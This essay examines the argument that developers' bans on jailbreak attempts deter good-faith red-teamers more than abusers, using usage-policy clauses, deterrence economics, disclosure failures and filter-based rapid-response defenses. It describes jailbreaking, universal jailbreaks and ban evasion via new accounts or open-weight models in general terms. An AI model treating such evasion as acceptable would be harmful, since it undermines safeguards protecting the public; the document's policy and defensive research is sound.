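# The asymmetric deterrence argument against banning jailbreak attempts

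## What developers forbid and the argument against forbidding it

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon, and many also run filters that block dangerous questions or answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what these safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks work on a single request, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology, so someone who has one can reuse it for new requests.

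Some people try to jailbreak models to get harmful help, while others want to find flaws and report them before they are abused. The second practice is known as red teaming, after the security exercise in which one team plays the attacker. Most large developers forbid both unless the user has permission. Critics make what is called the asymmetric deterrence argument, that this rule deters the wrong people because honest researchers obey it while people bent on abuse open another account or move to another model. Judging the argument requires knowing exactly what developers forbid and what they do to people who break the rules.

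### The current clauses

A developer's terms of service are the contract that a user accepts in order to use the product. Its usage policy lists acceptable and unacceptable uses, and usually goes well beyond what the law forbids. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that a user who breaks the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, and that the developer can respond by closing the account or going to court. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, are expressly a contract that includes the usage policy.

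Under the heading of platform abuse, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to "intentionally bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails established within our products". The current version, which took effect on November 12, 2026, gives jailbreaking and prompt injection (slipping instructions to a model through the text it reads) as examples. It exempts people who have Anthropic's prior authorization.

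OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, are briefer. They list both "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing" as forbidden uses, a few lines below terrorism and weapons development. Because these are separate entries, the ban on testing seems to cover even testers who never get past a safeguard.

SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, which makes the Grok models, has similar rules. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) lists "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" among the ways of damaging the service, and exempts members of an official red team and anyone with the company's written consent. Grok also runs inside the social network X, where X's own terms apply instead, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). X (2025) announced that its terms from January 15, 2026 would add prohibitions against interfering with its services. According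 to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, misuse now includes attempts to bypass the platform's controls through "jailbreaking" or through prompt engineering or injection. The comparable list in X's 2024 terms had no such phrase.

Anthropic and SpaceXSI forbid jailbreak attempts made without permission, whatever their purpose, and OpenAI's word "unsolicited" suggests the same rule. An unauthorized researcher who reports every flaw to the developer is in breach, just like someone who wants to build a bomb.

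The pattern extends beyond these companies. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in place in November 2025. All five prohibited platform abuse, which often included breaching guardrails and evading bans. The researchers concluded that independent work on how easily guardrails fail "would be prohibited", despite its importance. They studied only the text of the terms and acknowledge as a limitation that they did not interview affected researchers, so the comparison shows what the terms forbid but not how people behave under them.

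Anthropic needs only to suspect a violation to warn a user or to slow down, limit, suspend or close the account. SpaceXSI may close an account without notice, at its sole discretion and with no refund unless the law requires one. Both OpenAI and SpaceXSI accept appeals. SpaceXSI's consumer terms also require users to cover the company's losses and legal fees if a claim arises from their breach of the rules. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) send most disputes to private arbitration but let either side ask a court for an order stopping abuse of the service.

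### The prohibition, the account ban and the lawsuit

Someone who objects to "banning jailbreaks" may have any of three things in mind, and the case for or against each one is different.

On its own, a written prohibition has no effect on a person who has not read it or does not care. Davidson and colleagues note that users tend not to read terms, so the wording probably matters most to people with a professional reason to look it up, such as researchers.

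To ban an account, a developer must notice something and then close or suspend that account. The ban does not depend on the clause about jailbreaking. OpenAI reserves the right to close an account if its use could cause harm to anyone. SpaceXSI reserves the right to withdraw its service for any reason, or for none where the law allows. Anthropic forbids weapons development, fraud and much else in separate clauses. Any of these companies could therefore delete its jailbreak clause and still close the account of a user who jailbreaks a model to get help with a weapon. The clause does make a ban easier to justify, and CryptoSlate describes X's new wording as a contractual hook for enforcement, but a developer with broad powers to close accounts can manage without it.

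A developer can also keep the rule but seldom enforce it. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's enforcement of its usage policy as often lax, but reported that many researchers were still hesitant to test its models. If that is right, a prohibition can deter people even when account bans are rare.

Researchers who break the terms also risk a lawsuit. A breach of the terms is a breach of contract, and Longpre and colleagues point to two American statutes that might give a developer further grounds to sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over unauthorized access to a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them against people who circumvent technical measures protecting copyrighted work. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that how the computer fraud statute applies to someone who only types prompts is a complicated legal question.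 Companies have used such laws against security researchers. The paper's example from generative AI is less direct. OpenAI, defending itself against a lawsuit by the *New York Times*, alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was not suing a researcher over a jailbreak, but the allegation might still worry a cautious university lawyer.

A developer can give up one of these and keep the others. If it promises never to sue researchers, it can still close their accounts. If it stops closing their accounts but keeps the rule, a careful researcher may still decide not to attempt jailbreaks.

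### The argument in steps

The argument turns on a contrast between two kinds of people. A good-faith researcher tests safeguards to find and report flaws, and avoids causing harm. Longpre and colleagues borrow their version of this idea from the US Department of Justice's definition of good-faith security research, and widen it to cover attempts to draw out any behavior that a usage policy normally disallows. A determined abuser wants harmful help enough to accept large costs in time, money or risk. With those two in place, the argument runs as follows:

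1. The prohibition restrains good-faith researchers, who obey it or fear the penalties for breaking it.
2. A determined abuser who loses an account can replace it. Throwaway accounts, which their users can lose at little cost because they are cheap and not tied to a real identity, make this easy.
3. A determined abuser can also change models, and in particular can turn to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.
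4. So the prohibition costs more safety than it buys.

Suppose a graduate student and an extortionist each find the same jailbreak. The student reads the clause banning jailbreak attempts, worries about losing an account needed to finish a thesis, and drops the matter without reporting it. The extortionist uses the jailbreak, loses the account a week later and opens a new one, with the flaw still unfixed.

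The conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone. It compares the safety lost with the safety gained, but the premises establish only that there is some loss and that the gain from one group of abusers is small. A critic needs two further assumptions. The first is that the missing research would have led developers to fix flaws. If a developer ignores reports, or already knows about the flaws from its own staff, scaring off outsiders loses little safety. The second concerns casual abusers, whom the premises don't cover. These are people who want harmful help but give up when getting it becomes slow, expensive or risky. If they account for most of the harm, and if the rule or the fear of a ban puts many of them off, the prohibition could be worth having even though every determined abuser ignores it.

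The argument also moves from premises about getting around account bans, by opening replacement accounts or switching to alternative models, to a conclusion about the written prohibition. This step is fair for determined abusers, because someone undeterred by losing accounts will hardly be stopped by a sentence in a usage policy. But it makes the argument stronger against the written rule than against account bans, which may still slow down abusers who can get around them.

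An abuser who switches models to escape a ban may lose some of the help that a new account would restore, because the other model may be less capable at the task. The size of that loss depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the closed ones, and that gap changes from month to month.

### Its first statement

The core of the argument comes from the paper by Longpre and colleagues, which 23 authors, most of them at universities, published on March 5, 2024. In the section on account suspensions, they warn that without protection for researchers "a mismatch can develop between malicious and non-malicious actors" because, they say, the penalties discourage well-meaning people from investigating the vulnerabilities that malicious people exploit. Eight of the 23 also wrote a summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, to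 accompany an open letter to AI companies. The summary repeats the sentence but replaces "mismatch" with "asymmetry".

This warning supplies the premise about researchers but does not depend on the premises that abusers can replace accounts or change models. The paper says that creating new accounts is "not trivial" for suspended researchers because of blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses. That counts somewhat against the idea that accounts are easy to replace, although a researcher who pays with a real card under a real name is a poor guide to what a criminal can manage. The paper also says that so many researchers work on Meta's Llama models because they can download the weights and run them locally, with no account to lose. Abusers can do this too, which supports the premise that they can change models.

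The paper also does not conclude that the prohibition does more harm than good. It grants that developers' terms "act as a deterrent to malicious behavior". It asks for a safe harbor, a promise by developers not to sue or ban researchers who keep to stated conditions, and maintains that this would leave existing enforcement against malicious misuse intact. One can accept its whole argument about the mismatch and still want developers to close abusers' accounts quickly and often. Critics who want the rule abolished also need the premises about accounts and models, and have to defend them separately.

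### Three replies

Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI publish their jailbreak clauses without arguing for them, so the arguments have to be reconstructed. There are three, and each is primarily an argument for account bans. They support the written rule only to the extent that the bans require it.

Every account ban forces an abuser to spend money, time and effort to get back in, and some will decide it isn't worth it. The nearest thing to a source for this is a complaint by Longpre and colleagues that repeated suspensions without refunds soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. They meant it as a criticism, but a defender of bans can point out that an abuser who pays for accounts faces the same bill.

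Even an abuser who always manages to get another account will struggle to run a large operation while the developer keeps closing accounts. This reply is inferred from Anthropic's usage policy, which forbids coordinating malicious activity across several accounts, automating account creation, and returning under a different account after a ban. The last rule also suggests that Anthropic expects some banned users to try to return.

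**Abuse signals.** Attempts to get past safeguards give the developer evidence about which accounts to watch and what kinds of misuse to prepare for. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that the new version draws on patterns of misuse the company had observed over the past year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance, but it does not say how many of these came to light through jailbreak attempts. A developer can also monitor for such attempts without forbidding them. A single attempt may mean very little, and Anthropic tells its own users that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". A run of blocked requests from the same account is more likely to be worth acting on, but a researcher testing the safeguards would produce the same pattern.

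## Why the same rule costs researchers more than abusers

A developer can apply the same rule and the same penalty, closing the account, to everyone, but the people it bans lose very different amounts. Economists' simple model of how such differences affect behavior clarifies what the asymmetric deterrence argument can and can't establish.

### The expected-penalty model

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offense if it offers more expected utility (satisfaction, weighted by how likely each outcome is) than anything else that person could do with the same time and resources. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offense as

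EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the offender's gain, p is the chance of punishment, f is the punishment expressed as a sum of money, and U converts money into satisfaction. Suppose that the alternative is to do nothing, and that the person is indifferent to risk, minding a 10% chance of losing $100 exactly as much as a certain loss of $10. The formula then reduces to a rule of thumb: act if the benefit is greater than p times f.

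According to Becker, some people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, not because their basic motivation does. This account fits jailbreaking, where a researcher and an extortionist may type the same prompts.

The figures below are invented, but they show how one rule can divide three people who are each considering a jailbreak attempt.

| | Private benefit | Chance of a ban | Loss if banned | Expected loss | Decision |
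|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good-faith researcher | $1,000 | 10% | $20,000 | $2,000 | Stops |
| Determined abuser | $500 | 60% | $50 | $30 | Goes ahead |
| Casual abuser | $20 | 60% | $50 | $30 | Stops |

The researcher's $20,000 loss comes from lost access, delay and damage to reputation. It is 400 times what either abuser would lose, so the researcher stops despite being one-sixth as likely to be banned. Becker similarly observed that a prison sentence of a given length generally costs more to a person who could earn more outside.

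The researcher would go ahead if the chance of a ban fell below 5%. The determined abuser would go ahead even if a ban were certain, because they would lose $50 and gain $500. At a 60% chance of a ban, the account would have to be worth more than $833 to deter them. The casual abuser goes ahead only if the chance is below 40%, so whether the rule deters them depends on how well the developer can detect abuse.

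The rule can still deter abusers even though it costs researchers more. Both abusers in the table face an expected loss of $30, but only the casual one stops. How many abusers the rule deters therefore depends on how many are casual, which can't be determined from the model. The real price of a replacement account may also be well above or below $50.

### Certainty and severity

Under the rule of thumb, doubling the chance of a ban has the same effect as doubling the loss, but Becker showed that this changes when people care about risk. Someone who enjoys risk responds more to an increase in the chance of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in its size, while someone who dislikes risk responds more to the size. Becker cites early studies of seven felonies in the United States, which usually found that the chance of conviction had the larger effect, and he inferred that offenders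 tend to like risk.

Researchers with careers to protect are probably risk-averse. Suppose the researcher in the table has $30,000 in savings, and that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction, which is a common way to model caution. The 10% chance of losing $20,000 would then deter them from any attempt with a private benefit below about $2,900. Someone indifferent to risk would go ahead for anything over $2,000.

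Later research on crime supports the emphasis on certainty. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence* (2013) found that studies of changes in police presence consistently show deterrent effects, whereas lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of another Nagin review, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

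In a later chapter, also titled *Deterrence*, Nagin refined the claim, arguing that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, for example, punishments become much harsher at 18, when offenders move from juvenile to adult courts. A careful study of individual crime histories there found only a very small drop in offending at that age, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

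Certainty still needs some penalty to deter anyone. Nagin describes a randomized trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines, in which the threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive. The researchers called this the "miracle of the cells". Nagin takes the name as a reminder that certainty "must result in a distasteful consequence", though the consequence can be mild.

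A user with a throwaway account may face no such consequence. A developer could detect the determined abuser in the table every time, achieving the certainty that Nagin recommends, and still not deter that person. Casual abusers are easier to deter, because some of them would mind losing even an account they could quickly replace.

A developer that tries to make up for poor detection with harsher penalties will mostly deter more researchers, while better detection would at least affect casual abusers. In Becker's model, if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can save money by catching fewer of them and punishing each one more heavily. This works only if offenders have more to lose. A lawsuit, or a permanent ban from all of a company's products, is a heavier penalty for someone the company can identify, and a researcher with a university job and a real credit card is much easier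 to identify than someone with a throwaway account.

Nagin points out that an arrest alone can bring disapproval from friends and family and a loss of social and economic standing, and that these informal consequences may be far worse than the official penalties. A researcher whose university hears about an account ban could suffer similarly, even if the developer later restores the account, while an abuser using a false name has much less to fear.

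All this evidence comes from crime and the courts, and it may not fully apply to terms of service. A review of deterrence research from NSI (2024) also concluded that deterrence often works but that its effects are typically weak. In a 1993 study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. The thresholds in the table are therefore sharper than those in real behavior. Some casual abusers will go ahead when the model predicts they will stop, and others would have lost interest without any rule.

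### Fear of a mistaken ban

Not everyone knows exactly what the rule forbids, and the developer will sometimes punish people who haven't broken it. The table doesn't account for either problem. Lawyers say that a law has a chilling effect when it discourages people from doing things that it permits. *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) gave what became the leading account of this effect. As Penney (2022) explains in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Schauer began from the fact that courts make mistakes, so even people who know that they are within the law have to consider that "lawful conduct may nonetheless be punished". In Becker's model, this means that innocent people also face a p greater than zero. Vague laws and the cost of defending a case add to the fear.

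Schauer was writing about lawful speech, so his reasoning only partly applies to jailbreaking. A researcher who jailbreaks a model without permission has broken the rules, so banning that researcher would not be a factual mistake. The reasoning applies better to research that comes close to breaking the rules, such as a study of how a model handles questions about extremism, where some prompts might look like attempts to get past a safeguard. Longpre and colleagues complained in 2024 that developers often claimed in their documentation to support independent research but didn't make clear when evaluation or red teaming would comply with the rules. Researchers without a developer's permission still have to guess how a reviewer or an automated filter will interpret their prompts.

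How much evidence a developer requires before banning someone also affects researchers. Kaplow analyzed the equivalent choice for courts in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, and found that an authority can increase deterrence either by accepting weaker evidence, which discourages more people from useful conduct, or by putting more effort into enforcement, which costs money. Similarly, a developer can ban people after a few blocked prompts, which is cheap but will ban researchers too, or it can pay someone to review what the user was trying to do.

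The number of researchers whom developers have banned by mistake could be a very misleading measure of the damage. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argued that demanding stronger proof can increase the number of false convictions in some settings, because people become more willing to do harmless things that look suspicious. Conversely, if a rule frightened off every researcher, the developer would have none to ban and could truthfully report that it had made no mistakes.

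Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015), in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, suggested that ambiguity about the chance of detection may deter offenders by making the risk seem greater. If casual abusers of AI models react in the same way, a developer has a reason to keep its detection methods secret. It can still publish clear conditions for the research it allows without revealing how it finds people who ignore them.

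Penney doubts that fear of punishment explains most chilling effects. A large body of experiments suggests that people often don't weigh pros and cons the way that theory requires, and many don't know the law. Penney argues that people who hold back are mainly conforming to what they take to be a social norm.

This could explain why Longpre and colleagues reported hesitation among researchers despite OpenAI's lax enforcement. The expected-penalty model doesn't explain that hesitation well. If the chance of a ban were really 1%, the researcher in the table would face an expected loss of $200 and go ahead. Under the model, researchers would hesitate only if they overestimated the chance, were very averse to risk, or feared something much worse than a ban, such as a lawsuit. If Penney is right, a clause that lists jailbreaking alongside serious abuses may put researchers off simply by marking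 it as improper. A promise not to punish them would then do less good than the model predicts, unless the developer also changed the wording.

### Benefits that go to other people

Suppose the researcher's work would lead the developer to fix a flaw, and that the fix would spare other people $15,000 of harm. With the researcher's own $1,000, the total benefit is $16,000, compared with an expected loss of $2,000. The researcher still stops, because the $15,000 goes to strangers and the researcher weighs only the $1,000 against the expected loss. The rule therefore over-deters researchers by discouraging work whose total benefits far exceed its costs.

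Economists call such effects on other people externalities. Abusers ignore them too, but in their case the effects are harmful. Someone who gains $500 by doing $10,000 of damage has a reason to go ahead unless a penalty offsets the gain. A penalty on research discourages work that researchers already had too little incentive to do. The usual remedy for a beneficial externality is a payment, such as a reward for reporting flaws.

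The $2,000 also differs from a fine. A fine transfers money to others, so Becker counts its cost to society as roughly zero apart from the expense of collecting it. Prison hurts the prisoner and also costs other people money. An account ban resembles prison in that nobody gains the months a banned researcher loses.

A defender of the rule should question the $15,000 figure. If the developer already knew about the flaw or would have ignored the report, deterring the attempt would cost little more than the $1,000 the researcher had hoped to gain.

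### The test of net effect

In the essay, Becker asked how many offenses a society should permit and proposed choosing the penalties that minimize the total loss from crime, enforcement and punishment. In a later lecture, Becker added that the state should consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people.

Kaplow brought chilling effects into this kind of calculation. In the model, some people have an opportunity to do something harmful and others to do something harmless that might look suspicious. If an authority becomes readier to punish, it deters more of the first group but also discourages more of the second. The best policy is where the two effects balance:

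f<sub>H</sub> × (h − b<sub>H</sub>) = γ × p<sub>B</sub>′ × f<sub>B</sub> × b<sub>B</sub>

On the left, f<sub>H</sub> is the number of people on the verge of a harmful act, h is the harm each would do, and b<sub>H</sub> is what each would gain. On the right, f<sub>B</sub> and b<sub>B</sub> are the same number and gain for harmless acts, γ is how common harmless opportunities are compared with harmful ones, and p<sub>B</sub>′ is how quickly mistaken punishments increase as correct ones do. Harmless acts in Kaplow's model benefit only the person who does them, so b<sub>B</sub> would have to include the gains that jailbreak research can bring to many others.

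For a rule that is either in place or not, a simpler version is enough:

Net effect = (abusers deterred × harm avoided per abuser) − (researchers deterred × safety value lost per researcher)

The rule reduces harm if the result is positive. Two invented rules show why counting the people deterred on each side isn't enough.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusers deterred | 20 | 1,000 |
| Harm avoided per abuser | $50,000 | $100 |
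| Researchers deterred | 100 | 10 |
| Safety value lost per researcher | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Net effect | +$800,000 | −$400,000 |

The ratio of researchers to abusers that a rule deters does not by itself determine whether the rule reduces harm. Rule A deters five times as many researchers as abusers and still reduces harm, while Rule B increases harm despite deterring a hundred abusers for every researcher.

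A real rule might resemble Rule B if the abusers who give up easily are also the ones who would have done little damage. If 900 casual abusers would each do $500 of harm and 100 determined ones would each do $100,000, a rule that stopped all the casual abusers and no others would deter 90% of the people but prevent only about 4% of the harm. But people who give up easily aren't always fairly harmless. Someone about to do something terrible on impulse might still stop at the first obstacle.

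The value of research is likely to be just as uneven. Perhaps 99 researchers out of 100 would find nothing new, and one would find a universal jailbreak. Fixing it would prevent $1 million of harm. That averages $10,000 per researcher, but all of it comes from one person, and the developer can't tell in advance whether its rule will deter that person. Some of the $1 million may be harm that determined abusers would have done, since the fix stops them from using the jailbreak even if they don't care about losing an account.

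The test should count only what the rule changes, so it should not count harm as avoided when an abuser gets the same help from another model.

The test can also give different results for the written prohibition and for account bans. Suppose that together they deter 500 casual abusers, who would each have done $1,000 of harm, and 50 researchers, whose work was worth $20,000 each in safety. The net effect is a loss of $500,000. Now suppose the developer deletes the prohibition but keeps closing the accounts of people who seek harmful help. If 450 of the abusers still stay away and 40 of the researchers return, the account bans alone produce a net gain of $250,000. Adding the prohibition back would deter another 50 abusers but also 40 researchers, turning that gain into a $500,000 loss.

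A defender of the prohibition can reply that more than 50 abusers would come back if the clause were removed. If the clause leads a developer to close accounts for failed attempts, before anyone has got harmful help, it raises the chance of a ban. The casual abuser in the first table stopped at a 60% chance but would go ahead at 30%, when the expected loss is $15 and the benefit is $20. The strength of this reply depends on whether developers would stop acting on failed attempts without the clause. They wouldn't have to, because they reserve broad powers to close accounts.

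## What researchers stop doing, and what developers lose by it

Most of the evidence that the prohibition restrains good-faith researchers comes from researchers describing their own worries. No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked how many projects people gave up because of a usage policy, so nobody knows how much research is missing. The evidence is better on why people who find a jailbreak often don't report it, and on how much a developer can do with a report.

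### Researchers' own accounts

Longpre and colleagues drew on informal discussions among themselves and with others who test AI systems. Two themes were that a suspended researcher loses more than the study that provoked the suspension, because other projects depend on the same access, and that many researchers wait to see what the first people to try something get away with, then stay within those limits. If so, a few suspensions could influence many people who have never lost an account.

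Fear can also change what researchers study and share without stopping their work, and a count of abandoned projects would miss these changes. According to the same discussions, researchers might study milder attacks instead of more dangerous ones, test text rather than images, or share their most sensitive findings only with close contacts.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. It withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many suspensions there were or which rules the companies invoked. It describes one case, in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist after tests for what the artist called visual plagiarism. The artist was researching copyright, not trying to get dangerous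 help.

The paper also acknowledges that its sample is skewed. It includes only people who chose to do safety research, not those who decided against it, had no access to the systems, or were too worried about the law to begin. The people the rule deterred most are therefore missing, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. But the paper argued for a safe harbor, and the researchers who wrote it and their colleagues may have been more worried than most.

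Later publications add little to this. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief based on the same paper, notes that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed the open letter asking for a safe harbor. Their signatures show that they dislike the rules, but not that they dropped projects because of them. HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to report flaws, said in January 2026 that legal ambiguity can slow the discovery of flaws in AI, but it was promoting its own safe harbor at the time.

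### The preference for open models

Longpre and colleagues reported that most of the research they knew of was on Meta's Llama 2 and similar models, or on OpenAI's models. Llama's popularity fits the premise, since researchers can run it without an account. The popularity of OpenAI's models fits less well, because OpenAI had a prohibition and could close accounts. Researchers tested its models anyway because they were powerful, widely used and easy to reach through a programming interface, and because enforcement was often lax.

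The preference for open models has lasted. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested seven open models, chosen to cover those that recent jailbreak studies use. Two were versions of Llama 2, which dates from 2023. But researchers have other reasons to prefer open models. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), which tried 70 jailbreaks on 15 open models, left closed models out of its main experiments because testing them at that scale would have cost too much. Researchers also often need to see a model's internal calculations or return to the same version months later, and closed models rarely allow either.

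When researchers concentrate on open models, whatever the reason, developers of closed models learn less about their own defenses. A study of a three-year-old open model may reveal a general weakness, but it can't show whether an attack exploiting that weakness would get past the filters around a company's newest product.

### Research that goes ahead anyway

Researchers have published widely on jailbreaks despite the prohibition. *SoK* (2026), a review of literature up to August 2026, found 271 candidate studies or methods on attacks and 88 on defenses. After screening, it listed 116 distinct jailbreaks.

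Some of this work openly targets companies that forbid it. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports jailbreaks of systems run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and names all three. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports tests on commercial models, and the researchers sent their findings to the same three companies. People who were very afraid of losing their accounts would be unlikely to send a developer evidence that they had broken its rules.

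Some people outside universities also look for jailbreaks in public. Shortly after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, someone claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* calls this person an AI hacker and reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

This evidence rules out the strong version of the premise, that the prohibition stops all independent research. It counts less against the weaker version, that the prohibition stops some of it. The 271 studies are only those that people carried out, so there is no way to tell from them whether there would have been 280 or 800 without the prohibition.

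In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) answered the objection by saying that research groups with direct connections to the AI companies do much of the existing work, while thousands of less connected researchers "may be unwilling to take the legal or personal risk" of breaking the terms. The claim is tentative, because they offered no count of those researchers or of the work they would have done.

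### Which work is most likely to be missing

These accounts suggest that the prohibition most deters junior or unaffiliated people who want to test whether closed models will help with serious harms. A professor with friends at the company can ask someone to restore an account, but a student may not know anyone to ask. Longpre and colleagues also reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programs. The prohibition does little to deter people who study open models, work for a developer under contract, or don't mind losing an account.

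The ban's effect is hardest to judge for high-risk subjects, because researchers have other reasons to avoid them that would remain if the clause were deleted. Longpre and colleagues note that asking a model for certain material can itself be a crime in some countries, whatever the purpose, particularly with systems that generate images or video. A careful chemist might also decide that nobody should be getting a model to produce weapon instructions on a home computer.

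If the missing research is mostly on closed models and serious harms, the existing literature does little to make up for it. Anthropic or Google might learn very little from another 50 papers on Llama 2.

### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

A researcher can ignore the prohibition, find a serious flaw, and still fail to get it fixed. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave describe how this happens in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.

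In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, the maker of the Grok models, at the email address listed for model problems in the rules of the company's flaw-reporting program. The email contained screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper did the research and reported the flaw despite the prohibition, as the argument assumes a good-faith researcher would do without one. The developer apparently did nothing. It may have fixed the flaw without replying, but a researcher who hears nothing has little reason to report the next one.

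Barton-Cooper and Gleave list usage policies among the obstacles to reporting, because anyone who reports a jailbreak also admits to having broken the rules. Most of their complaints are about other things. Several large developers have no official way to report jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic run paid programs for weapons-related jailbreaks, but participants must sign nondisclosure agreements that can silence them indefinitely, even after the developer has fixed the flaw. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another company affected by the same jailbreak. Developers judge for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is, often by unpublished standards, and have an incentive to play it down. Many people avoid these problems by posting their jailbreaks on X, where abusers can read them too.

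Well-known organizations also have trouble getting developers to act on their findings. FAR.AI has many contacts at the companies, and they listen to its findings, but they dispute how serious the findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may also fear creating a written record that could help someone sue them later.

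*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* drew a similarly mixed response from developers. The researchers wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again in May, got no meaningful feedback, and resorted to contacting individual employees whose addresses they found on research papers. OpenAI thanked them and passed their findings to the responsible teams. They reported to Google twice through the feedback tool in its Gemini app. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who tried the same tool, found that it let them complain about a particular answer but gave them nowhere to explain the jailbreak behind it.

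Some researchers never try to report the jailbreaks they find. *ADVERSA* was published without notice to any of the three companies, on the grounds that its jailbreaks used widely known approaches and revealed nothing new. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found that telling the affected company before publishing was not yet common. Many of those papers dealt with other kinds of attack, so the finding applies only loosely to jailbreaks. Still, it suggests that the field had not adopted a practice well established in computer security, and a change in the terms of service would not by itself lead researchers to adopt it.

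| Obstacle | What it interferes with | Would deleting the jailbreak clause remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The prohibition | Testing, and admitting to it | Mostly, though the developer could still close accounts |
| No channel for jailbreak reports | Reporting | No |
| Nondisclosure agreements | Reporting, and warning other developers | No |
| Developers judging severity themselves | Fixing | No |
| Researchers' habits | Reporting | No |

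The prohibition causes only the loss in the first row, though its critics sometimes blame it for all of them. The other obstacles also reduce what a developer would gain by dropping the prohibition. A developer that opened a good reporting channel would get more from outside research, and so would lose more by keeping researchers away.

### What one report is worth

A jailbreak report can help a developer much more than stopping one attacker. Banning an abuser stops one account, at least for a while. With a working jailbreak, the developer can reproduce the attack, generate many variations on it, and train a filter to recognize them. The developer then runs the filter on everyone's requests, so it works just as well against a throwaway account opened that morning as against an old one, and the developer doesn't need to know who the abusers are.

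Suppose, with invented figures, that abusers use a certain jailbreak 40 times a week, and that the developer would have found it without help after ten weeks. A report on the first day, followed by an immediate fix that blocks 90% of attempts, would stop 360 of the 400 attempts over those ten weeks. If banning one abuser prevents five attempts, the report prevents as many as 72 bans would. But if the developer would have found the jailbreak a day later anyway, the report would stop only about five attempts, as many as one ban. Much of a report's value therefore depends on how long the flaw would otherwise have stayed open.

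Developers and some researchers disagree about how easy such fixes are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google has argued that problems of this kind need long-term work across several disciplines. They reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three models, each with a filter that screened incoming requests. The researchers gave the defense one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same approach to other harmful requests. The researchers trained the filter on these imitations and on harmless requests.

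The best version of this defense cut the success rate of the six strategies by 99.6% on average, and that of altered versions the filter had not seen by 93.6%. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Much of the improvement came from training on the imitations. Attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time after training without them and about 1.3% with the full set.

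That was a laboratory test with known attacks, and people who know how the defense works might design attacks to beat it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a similar method in a commercial filter sold by the Chinese company Sangfor. Starting from about 30 examples of a new type of attack or harmful content, the system generated roughly 4,000 training samples and produced an updated filter within 16 to 24 hours. This took staff about two hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats and failed on one that used languages for which it had little data.

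The researchers also tested the filter on three sets of published jailbreaks that they had kept out of its training. They scored it out of 100, deducting points for missed attacks and for blocked harmless requests. Its scores rose from 71–82 before the updates to 92–97 after all of them. This is good evidence that a fix can work on jailbreaks other than the ones used to make it, though the filter handled only single requests or exchanges, not long conversations.

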